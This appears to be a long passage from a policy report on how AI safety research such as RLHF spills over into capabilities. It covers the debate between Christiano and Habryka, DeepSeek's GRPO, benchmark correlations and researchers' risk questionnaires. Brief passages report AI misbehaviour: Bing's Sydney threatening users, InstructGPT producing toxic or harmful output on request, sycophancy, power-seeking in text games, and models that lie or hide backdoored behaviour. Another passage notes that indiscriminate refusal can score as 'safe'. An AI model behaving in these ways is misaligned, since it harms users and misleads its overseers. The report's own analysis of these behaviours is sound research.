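Among the exams shown here, scores rose by up to 11.6 points and fell by up to 6.3, but the average across all the exams barely changed. OpenAI left out questions that need a written answer because a model that follows instructions would have had an advantage on them. That is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but customers mostly want written answers, so the exams miss much of what RLHF was good for.

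Together, these results show that RLHF did little for raw ability, which is the most that someone can get out of a model with skill and patience, but a great deal for usefulness, which is what a person gets by asking. The big gains in raw ability came from other sources. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both gone through RLHF, but *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* reports that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top 10%.

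The distinction should only partly reassure a state that is deciding what to share. Most people in a ministry or an army are not skilled at prompting, and even with a good prompt, GPT-3 did not match InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm, and that it wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Later developers trained their models to refuse such requests, but whoever controls the training can omit this step.

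### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano published his post in January 2023 in response to people in AI safety who thought RLHF had hastened dangerous systems by making AI more profitable. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, challenged him in the comments.

Christiano first claimed that RLHF mattered little commercially because imitation learning worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was designed as a conversational assistant, it was easy to use, and the public didn't know how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only by imitating good conversations. Another commenter agreed that the free and convenient chat window explained most of the excitement.

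Habryka replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano pointed out that this overlooked the improvements in GPT-3.5. Habryka also argued that earlier chatbots had failed because companies could not stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this than examples did.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have built RLHF. Christiano thought someone was bound to build it once it mattered commercially, and that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he credited with building ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. He wanted an example of a team with no connection to Christiano. He noted that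 years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

The third disagreement was about how much ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities. Habryka guessed that it had done as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano called this unreasonable, but he was thinking of OpenAI, while Habryka meant the whole industry, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano then said he could probably accept the figure.

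Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the effect of the money. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and speed it up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. He worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

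These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not the invention of RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which on his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. In a later footnote, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Christiano also argued, independently of these numbers, that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they found out what it could do. He expected this later rush to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He also thought most useful safety work would happen once researchers had systems closer to the dangerous kind, so time gained early was worth less than time gained late. A critic could answer that a delay still gives governments time to prepare,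 but this helps only if they use it, and few people outside the field were paying attention before ChatGPT.

### Sydney and the other evidence

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, and it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka returned to the discussion and argued that Sydney settled the question of imitation. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on conversations without RLHF. If so, Habryka wrote, RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one.

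The case is weaker than it looks, because it depends on Gwern's guess about how Sydney was trained. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation learning badly. Sydney often repeated itself, whereas OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-002 and Google's dialogue model LaMDA did not, and neither of those used RLHF in the full sense. Microsoft also kept the product and, within two weeks of the launch, limited conversations to five exchanges because Sydney behaved worst in long ones. The limit made the chatbot less useful, but it was the kind of crude fix Christiano had expected companies to find.

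Better evidence was already available. InstructGPT's contractors had also compared the full model with one of the same size trained only to imitate demonstrations, and they preferred the full model 73% of the time. If imitation had worked equally well, the figure would have been about 50%. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had found that training on ranked preferences did much better than imitation, though it compared training objectives rather than finished chatbots. The claim that imitation worked "nearly as well" is therefore hard to defend as a description of what people preferred in 2022.

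However, training on demonstrations had already achieved a lot. The contractors preferred the resulting model to GPT-3 with its best prompt, and training it took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days. A company could probably have launched a popular chatbot with it. The larger problem would have been its worst answers rather than its average ones, as one commenter suggested, because a company decides whether to release a chatbot partly by how badly it can misbehave. Unlike demonstrations, which show a model what to do, human comparisons of its answers can also mark what it should avoid. The published evaluations mostly measure overall answer quality, so they cannot settle this part of the argument.

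Imitation training and RLHF also overlap. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training a model to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. This method relies on people judging what a model has written, which is the central idea of RLHF, and some commenters counted it as a kind of reinforcement learning. If developers had turned to such methods instead of RLHF, they would still have used much of what Christiano's team had worked on.

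Someone else would very likely have applied RLHF to a large language model, because the idea was not new and many groups were already close to doing so. Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier papers, going back to 2006, on learning or optimising from human ratings, rankings or preferences. They described their own contribution as making the approach work with modern neural networks on harder tasks. By 2019, researchers elsewhere had also used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and summarising.

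Habryka was right, though, that the major laboratories were slow. When Google described LaMDA in 2022, it had trained the model with supervised methods, asking people for absolute ratings instead of comparisons. DeepMind did use human feedback that year to train GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. But Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI by then, co-wrote the GopherCite paper, so GopherCite fails Habryka's test of independence. The recipe had been public for years, but companies with a great deal to gain from it had mostly left it alone because they lacked evidence that it would pay until ChatGPT succeeded.

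Most plausibly, safety researchers brought RLHF forward by several months to a few years, and thereby AI as a whole by much less. Even Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT is under four months. He and Christiano were both guessing, and no later event has tested their numbers. If others would soon have built RLHF, its early arrival did less harm, but it also deserves less credit as safety research, because the benefit was only a head start. Christiano accepted this, and valued the head start because it let researchers begin sooner on the problems that RLHF leaves unsolved.

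### How the method reached Chinese developers

A Chinese laboratory could learn RLHF without direct American help, because the papers from 2017 to 2022 set out the loss function, the drift penalty, the number of prompts and the instructions for contractors. Anthropic also published its comparisons of helpful answers, since Bai and colleagues hoped that releasing such data would become standard practice in safety research. A team elsewhere still needed a capable language model, people to compare answers and the engineering skill to keep the training stable. A capable model became easy to get in 2023, when Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models.

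In October 2023 a team at Peking University published *Safe RLHF*, which addresses a conflict that Anthropic had found between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model rewarded for avoiding harm may refuse reasonable requests, and one rewarded for helping may assist a criminal. The team asked people to judge the two qualities separately, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and then maximised the reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. They tested this on Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA. So a Chinese university improved an American safety technique on an American model 19 months after the InstructGPT paper and published the result openly, an exchange that helped safety research in both countries.

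The next step had more to do with capabilities. PPO needs a second large network, called a value model, to estimate how much reward to expect, which takes a lot of memory and computation. In early 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

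advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times, and the one right answer earns a reward of 1 while the three wrong ones earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. The saving in computing resources matters most to companies short of advanced chips.

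DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, it replaced human judgement with automated checks, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct or whether a program passed its tests. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning and recheck its own work. This reinforcement learning raised performance on hard problems, which the RLHF of 2022 had hardly done.

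This kind of training comes only partly from RLHF. It keeps the general procedure, in which a language model writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards the better ones. R1's training also kept a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and much of the practical knowledge about running reinforcement learning on language models came from RLHF projects. But this part of the training drops the human comparisons and the reward model learned from them, which were the reason for calling RLHF safety research. A checkable answer works like the score in a video game, and reinforcement learning had used such scores long before 2017. Christiano and colleagues had wanted a method for tasks without such a score.

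DeepSeek still needed reward models trained on preferences for its finished product, R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the company added examples of clear writing when it trained R1. In a final round of reinforcement learning, it kept the checkable rewards for maths and code, and used the preference-trained reward models to make R1's other answers helpful and harmless.

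## How can spillover be measured?

Researchers can look for capability spillover by comparing the scores of many models, or by testing one model with and without a technique. They can also work out how much training compute would have given the same improvement, or trace what other developers later did with the research. These methods measure different things. For example, finding that more capable models tend to be safer does not show that a particular safety technique makes a model more capable.

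### Comparing many models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. If so, a developer can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

The study covered 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To get one capability score for each model, Ren and colleagues first put the benchmarks on a common scale:

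*z* = (model's score − average score of all models) / standard deviation

They then added up each model's 12 results, giving each benchmark a weight *w*:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the result works much like an average. With equal weights of 0.289, a model one standard deviation above average on all 12 benchmarks would score 12 × 0.289 = 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, a version of Qwen-1.5, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

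Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

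| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
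| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text designed to defeat refusals | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with capability at least as strongly as an ordinary capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. The strong negative correlation for WMDP is expected, because a model that answers more biology questions correctly also answers more questions about dangerous biology correctly.

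Small differences between tests can change the result. BBQ, a test of social bias, has both ambiguous questions and questions that contain enough information to answer. The correlation is −37.3% for the first kind and 76.8% for the second. BBQ's designers included the second kind only for comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported results on it as a measure of safety.

### How far to trust the correlations

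Twenty-six models is a small sample. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 33% among 26 unrelated models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 65%. The range for ETHICS is roughly 60% to 90%, so the strong correlations are much more reliable than the weak ones. Many of the models were also related, since eight were different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and five were Meta's Llama models. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) found that models from one organisation perform more alike on safety tasks than models from different organisations, so eight versions of Qwen provide much less information than eight unrelated models would.

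Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that a small sample can mislead. They ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The result also depended on the choice of score. Using each model's average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU across the 20 models was 0.71.

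*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. This fits a pattern in the *Safetywashing* results, where tests of moral knowledge correlated with capability and tests of behaviour did not. But *PropensityBench* measured capability with a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, and *Safetywashing* had classed the same ranking as a safety benchmark, for alignment with human preferences. *Safetywashing* also treated GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a test for safety research, while Wang and colleagues used it to measure capability.

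Better statistics can't settle where safety ends and capability begins. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) note in *Position* that someone worried about misinformation would count stopping a model from inventing facts as alignment, while someone worried about AI systems taking control may object because it makes the system more competent.

Even a precise correlation would not give the effect of a technique. Models differ in size, training data, fine-tuning and the amount of safety work their developers did, and a correlation across models reflects all of these at once. Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows the difference clearly. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Suppose a model always claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time. Its Brier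 score has two parts:

(0.6 − 0.9)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33

The first part measures miscalibration and the second mostly reflects accuracy. If a technique trains the model to give 60% as its confidence, the first part disappears and the Brier score improves to 0.24, though the model answers no more questions correctly than before. Yet Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy across language models, because the second part dominates when models differ widely in accuracy. Using that correlation to predict spillover would have led to the rejection of a harmless technique.

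The opposite mistake is also possible. Sycophancy gets worse as models become more capable, but a method that stops a model from agreeing with users' errors could easily make its answers more accurate.

### Testing with and without the technique

The most direct way to measure a technique's effect is to apply it to one of two identical copies of a model and give both copies the same tests. OpenAI did this when it gave GPT-4 a set of exams before and after RLHF. Any difference in scores beyond chance must be due to the technique, because the copies differ in nothing else.

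The result still depends on what training the other copy receives. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model learned to program from solutions written by a larger one. It solved 7.5% of test problems before this training and 21.5% after it. When the researchers first ran the solutions and discarded those that failed, it solved 38.2%. Checking the solutions added 16.7 percentage points to the result of training alone, and training and checking together added 30.7. If a rival laboratory already trains on another model's solutions, only the 16.7-point gain from checking would be new to it.

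Techniques can also affect one another. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, combined six improvements. Its developers tested them by adding them one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the six steps seem to have done nothing or made the system slightly worse, but they might have helped in another order. A technique's effect also depends on the size of the model, as Anthropic's tests of RLHF on small and large models showed.

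Spillover of one or two points may matter to a government if many techniques each add that much, but effects that small are hard to tell from chance. A model that gets about half the questions right on a 500-question test has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between two such results, if they are independent, has a standard error of 3.2. A gain of two points could easily be luck. Giving both copies of the model the same questions reduces the error in the difference. Using 10,000 questions would reduce it to 0.7 points even if the results were independent.

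Measuring the safety gain takes the same care. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that evaluators have generally counted a refusal to answer a harmful question as safe, though newer work also measures whether the response is helpful. If only refusals count, a technique that makes a model refuse everything gets a perfect score. On R-Judge's main measure, a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested. A large safety gain with no spillover may therefore only mean that the model has started refusing requests or flagging records indiscriminately.

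Outsiders often can't run the comparison because they don't have the model from before the technique was applied. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* instead compared successive generations within a model family, since their training data should be fairly similar. This can narrow down which changes mattered, but a new generation usually includes several at once.

Ren and colleagues argue that the custom of holding the model constant doesn't last. Early research on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general capability. Later work shifted towards measures that did not, so a stronger model could score better without any new safety technique. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, rather than relying on researchers to do it.

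### Converting the gain into compute

Two points on a maths test and two points on a law exam may be very different achievements. To compare techniques, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute *C* and measure its performance.
2. Add the technique and measure the improved performance.
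3. Estimate *C*′, the compute needed to reach that improved performance without the technique.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the technique is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, and a gain of 1 means it achieved nothing. Researchers rarely train the extra models that step 3 calls for, so Davidson and colleagues worked from published results. Sometimes a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a minimum. In other cases they assumed that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. If *K* times the compute adds *G* points and the technique adds *g*, then

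compute-equivalent gain = *K*^(*g*/*G*)

The eightfold estimate for process supervision comes from this formula. A larger model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher on a maths benchmark, and process supervision added 8 points, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

The published values for one technique can vary enormously between tasks.

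| Technique | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 | about 2 |
| Toolformer (teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | more than 20 | none |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | more than 67 | about 5 |
| InstructGPT (imitation training and RLHF) | more than 3,900 | none |

The figure of 3,900 is the product of a gain of 30 from imitation training and a gain of 130 from RLHF. It is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what RLHF trains for, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. An official who asked how much spillover RLHF produces could honestly be told 1 or 3,900, depending on the benchmark.

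A very large gain can also mean that extra compute does little for the task. For the cleaned scientific text, the formula gave a gain of 1,700 on one maths benchmark, and 1.2 million when the model also generated many answers and took the most common one. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausible. If no model can do a task without the technique, as with many tasks that need an agent to run code or browse the web, no amount of compute would match the technique and the ratio has no meaning.

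The gain may also change with the size of the model, so its measured value can depend on the question. A leading laboratory may want to know how much more compute it would need to match the technique's results without using it, while a laboratory short of chips may want to know how much less compute it could use with the technique and still do as well as before. The two answers are the same only if the gain is the same at every scale.

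*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tried to predict such gains but found the existing data insufficient. Its forecasts also relied on an "average task" that nobody had properly defined. It recommends testing techniques directly on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, which would suit a government deciding what to share, since governments worry more about specific dangers such as cyberattacks than about average performance.

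### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory develops a safety technique and tests one model with and without it. With the technique, the model's safety score rises from 60 to 75 and its capability score from 50 to 52.

Some of the safety gain may have come from the extra capability. Suppose a comparison of many models shows that safety normally rises by 1.5 points for each point of capability. The two capability points would then account for 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 15 safety points, and the other 12 did not come with capability. (This step needs the slope of a line fitted to the models' scores. Spearman's correlation compares only rankings, so it cannot supply the 1.5.)

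Suppose developers would normally need 1.4 times the training compute to raise the capability score from 50 to 52. The compute-equivalent gain is 1.4, so the spillover is 1.4-fold. A rival with the same kind of model and no similar technique could then use 1,000 chips to reach a capability score that would otherwise take 1,400.

The result is less exact than it looks. If the margin of error on the capability gain is two points either way, the true gain lies between 0 and 4 points. Up to 6 of the safety points could then have come with capability, and the spillover could be anywhere from none to almost twofold (1.4 × 1.4), assuming each capability point corresponds to the same multiplier. The rate of 1.5 safety points per capability point also comes from differences between whole models, so capability points gained through this technique may not bring safety at that rate, or at all.

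The 12 remaining safety points may have commercial or military value of their own, as a fix for GPT-6.1 Astra would have had.

### What benchmarks miss

A benchmark measures how many set tasks a model completes, usually in a short test with clear answers. A business also cares how often the model fails badly, how much supervision it needs, what it costs to run and whether customers trust it. RLHF, for example, improved models' usefulness far more than it improved their exam scores.

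Wang and colleagues provide a rough check on how well academic tests predict practical work. For 20 models, they compared combined scores on MMLU and GPQA with success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer. The correlation was 0.60, so the academic tests are informative, but many models would change places if a company ranked them by their performance on the job. The simulation also leaves out price and the consequences of a serious mistake.

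Military usefulness is harder to measure from outside, because armed forces have little reason to publish how well their systems perform. They may need a system that runs on their own hardware, works with poor communications, and behaves predictably when an enemy tries to deceive it. A safety technique that makes a model resistant to deceptive inputs could therefore be useful to them without raising any public capability score. A state could reduce this uncertainty by testing the technique on realistic military tasks, but it would be measuring usefulness to its own forces and would have to guess at the usefulness to a rival's.

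### Tracing later use

Following a technique into later papers, software and products can reveal uses that no benchmark covers. An investigator would start with a list of safety papers, collect everything that cites them, and separate the work that uses their methods from the many citations that are only background. The investigator would then look for each method in public code and in companies' descriptions of their models, and check whether it improved capability or helped to sell a product. Repeating the process for a matched set of papers with no safety purpose would show whether safety papers contribute to capability work unusually often.

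It is unclear whether anyone has measured spillover across a large sample of safety papers. The evidence consists mostly of individual histories, such as the path from RLHF to DeepSeek's R1. Another example is "scalable oversight", which originally meant supervising AI systems that do things people do not fully understand. Ren and colleagues observe, citing two examples, that researchers increasingly use the term for step-by-step feedback that improves performance in mathematics. Such cases show that safety research can advance capabilities, but not how often it does, because people remember the safety papers that did and forget the rest.

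A large study of spillover is feasible. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and identified 18,574 that evaluate language models. They then measured how far each tested model was behind the best one available at the time. They name *Safetywashing* as the work most similar to theirs in method. However, they audit claims about what AI can do in fields such as medicine and law, and don't track the use of safety techniques in later systems.

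Their results also suggest that missing details would hamper a tracing study. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. If academics leave out such basic details, companies will probably disclose even less about how they train commercial models. Citations are also unreliable evidence, because a laboratory can use a published technique without citing it, or cite a famous paper only out of politeness. DeepSeek's use of a drift penalty in R1 shows that it drew on RLHF, but citation counts can't show how much worse R1 would have been without it, or how soon DeepSeek would have found a substitute.

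### When the results arrive

All four methods require the technique to exist. Until it does, researchers cannot test a model with and without it, convert its effect into compute, or trace its later use. A correlation across models may be available in advance if the benchmark is an old one, but it describes the benchmark and provides little information about a new technique.

Reasoning about the nature of the research is a poor substitute for measuring spillover. Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments for and against treating each area of safety as separate from capability, and found that these did not predict the correlations. In one area, resistance to misleading inputs, much the same arguments apply to two tests with very different results. Performance on ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, has a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while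 resistance to GCG's attacks has a correlation of −28.4%.

Delays in measuring spillover matter less for decisions about sharing than for decisions about funding. A laboratory that has finished a technique can privately compare models with and without it, estimate the compute-equivalent gain, and give both results to officials before publishing. Tracing spillover takes years and can only improve later decisions. A funder choosing between proposals has nothing to test yet and must rely on expert judgement or on questionnaires that researchers answer in advance.

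## What do existing screening frameworks ask about a piece of research?

Most existing screening frameworks ask researchers how others could misuse their work, and only a few ask directly about capability spillover. Some frameworks only require authors to write down their answers, while others require the work to stay secret until several people agree to release it.

### The X-risk questionnaire

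*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contains the most explicit screen for spillover, a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own work, usually as an appendix to their papers. An "x-risk", or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The first eight of the 15 questions are mainly about how the work might reduce such risks. Questions 9 to 14 are about capabilities, and the last is for other comments.

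The capability questions rest on the principle that research should improve safety relative to capabilities. A researcher could raise a model's score on a safety test by changing only the behaviour being tested, or by making the model more intelligent, which would raise its other scores too. Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They therefore want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capabilities at all.

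The running example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has encountered before. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But some methods improve anomaly detection without much change in accuracy, and these improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

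Which version of the principle applies matters a great deal to a state deciding what to share. If a technique raises a model's safety score from 60 to 90 and its capability score from 50 to 60, the ratio of safety to capability improves from 1.2 to 1.5, but a rival who receives the technique still gains 10 points of capability. A government that fears differential advance would need the stricter version.

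The six capability questions, in shortened form, are:

- **Question 9: How does the work improve safety more than capabilities?** Authors can answer this most simply by arguing that the work helps safety and has no appreciable effect on capabilities.
- **Question 10: How might it hasten capabilities or existential risks?** Authors have to argue against their own work. This is also the question most likely to bring up military uses.
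- **Question 11: Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?** Authors tick a box for yes, here and in the remaining questions. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick as some evidence of spillover, though not decisive evidence.
- **Question 12: Does it help with general goals?** The long list of goals includes efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. RLHF would plainly earn a tick.
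- **Question 13: Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill?** The question is about people. If cleverer people are better at something, cleverer models may be too. Ren and colleagues later measured this kind of link directly in models.
- **Question 14: Does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them?** A tick suggests relatively high spillover.

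The questionnaire has no passing score, and Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer is decisive. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on safety and on general capabilities, for instance through accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. But none of the six questions requires these measurements, so researchers can complete the questionnaire without testing anything.

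Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Christiano built basic RLHF for a similar reason. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems can be studied without more capable systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to improve capabilities. This reply weakens their case for caution, since advancing capabilities early does less harm if others would soon have made the same advance.

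### How authors have answered

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for five existing papers, two of which they had co-written. One of those introduced text-based games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To speed up their experiments, the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently. In the questionnaire they acknowledged that this contributed to capabilities research, but they left question 12 unticked because other tools already gave similar speedups.

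They reasoned similarly about a paper on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. The method made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train, so it seemed to carry an alignment tax. However, other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika left the boxes unticked because they saw this as a one-off improvement outside the original paper. Both judgements may be right, but they show that an author can identify some spillover, decide it is small, and leave the box empty.

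A third example, on detecting hidden malicious behaviour in a neural network, is closer to the concerns of rival states. Hendrycks and Mazeika observed that reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more and use it in more weapons. They thought strong incentives to build such weapons would exist anyway, and that the benefits of detection outweighed this risk.

Other researchers have since published their own answers. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. They used these patterns to monitor whether a model was lying, and altered them to change its behaviour. They answered question 9 by arguing that the work does not broadly improve capabilities, because "the underlying model is fixed and has its behavior nudged". Hendrycks and Mazeika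 were co-authors.

This is a weak reason to expect no spillover, because people can get much more out of a model without changing it, for instance by asking it to think step by step. Zou and colleagues also introduced methods that tune a model's internal representations, and reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues later found that TruthfulQA scores tend to rise with capability. That is a good reason to check whether the technique also raised capability, but the answer to question 9 cites no test. The only danger given under question 10 is that people may worry less about deceptive AI and therefore race harder, which is a different problem from spillover.

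Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, studied how to find errors in a model whose answers people cannot verify. They looked for answers that contradict each other, since at least one of them must be wrong. For example, rotating a chess position without pawns or castling does not change how good it is for a player, but the chess engine Leela sometimes gave sharply different estimates for the original and rotated positions.

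On question 9 they wrote, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." They left the boxes for questions 11 to 14 empty. Removing the ideas was a sensible precaution, and it shows that a screen can change a paper as well as block it. But readers cannot judge how dangerous the missing ideas were, or whether a competent engineer could work them out from what remained. Fluri and colleagues conceded that later work on passing such checks could improve capabilities, and added that this is true of all research on evaluation. Their own results suggest a link, since Leela's consistency failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 when it did eight times as much search for moves.

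The frankest answers come from Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, a paper about specialised feedback. RLHF usually treats everyone who compares answers as equally reliable, although a person may judge one subject well and another badly. They modelled the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*r*A − *r*B)))

where *r*A and *r*B are the true values of the options and *b* is the person's reliability on that comparison. If A is better by one point, someone with a reliability of 3 chooses it 95% of the time. With a reliability of 0.1 the figure is 52%, which is little better than tossing a coin.

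In one experiment, a simulated walking robot was trained on comparisons from four simulated judges with different expertise. The robot's average final reward was 259 when the training algorithm chose judges at random and 890 when it always chose the most reliable judge for each comparison. A real developer could not directly choose the most reliable judge, because nobody knows each person's reliability in advance.

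In the questionnaire, Daniels-Koch and Freedman conceded that better reward modelling might improve the most advanced language models and hasten the risks from them. It might also reduce the expertise needed to train a model, which would let more people misuse one. They still expected the research to reduce risk overall, because it could help AI perform tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. But they were uncertain, and thought readers with strong views on reward modelling in general would probably judge the paper by those views. They released their code openly despite these doubts.

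Authors can even complete the questionnaire for work that involves no experiments. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) discuss how the values of individuals, organisations, countries and humanity should fit together. They argue that their framework hastens AI capabilities only as any comprehensive model of society might. Their argument is plausible but rests entirely on general reasoning.

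None of these four groups supported its answers by testing a model's general capabilities with and without the work. Their answers also can't show how often the questionnaire stops a paper, because a researcher who decides not to publish after filling it in usually keeps the answers private too.

### Publication guidance and disclosure rules

Other frameworks cover more than spillover or give someone the power to withhold the work. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. OpenAI had recently released its model GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work.

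Partnership on AI's recommendations are all voluntary. The group asks authors to report what their paper contributes, why they did the work, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power they used. It asks research leaders to consider the consequences before the work is finished and to praise researchers who identify problems. It asks conferences and journals to add consequences to their review criteria and set up a separate review for risk.

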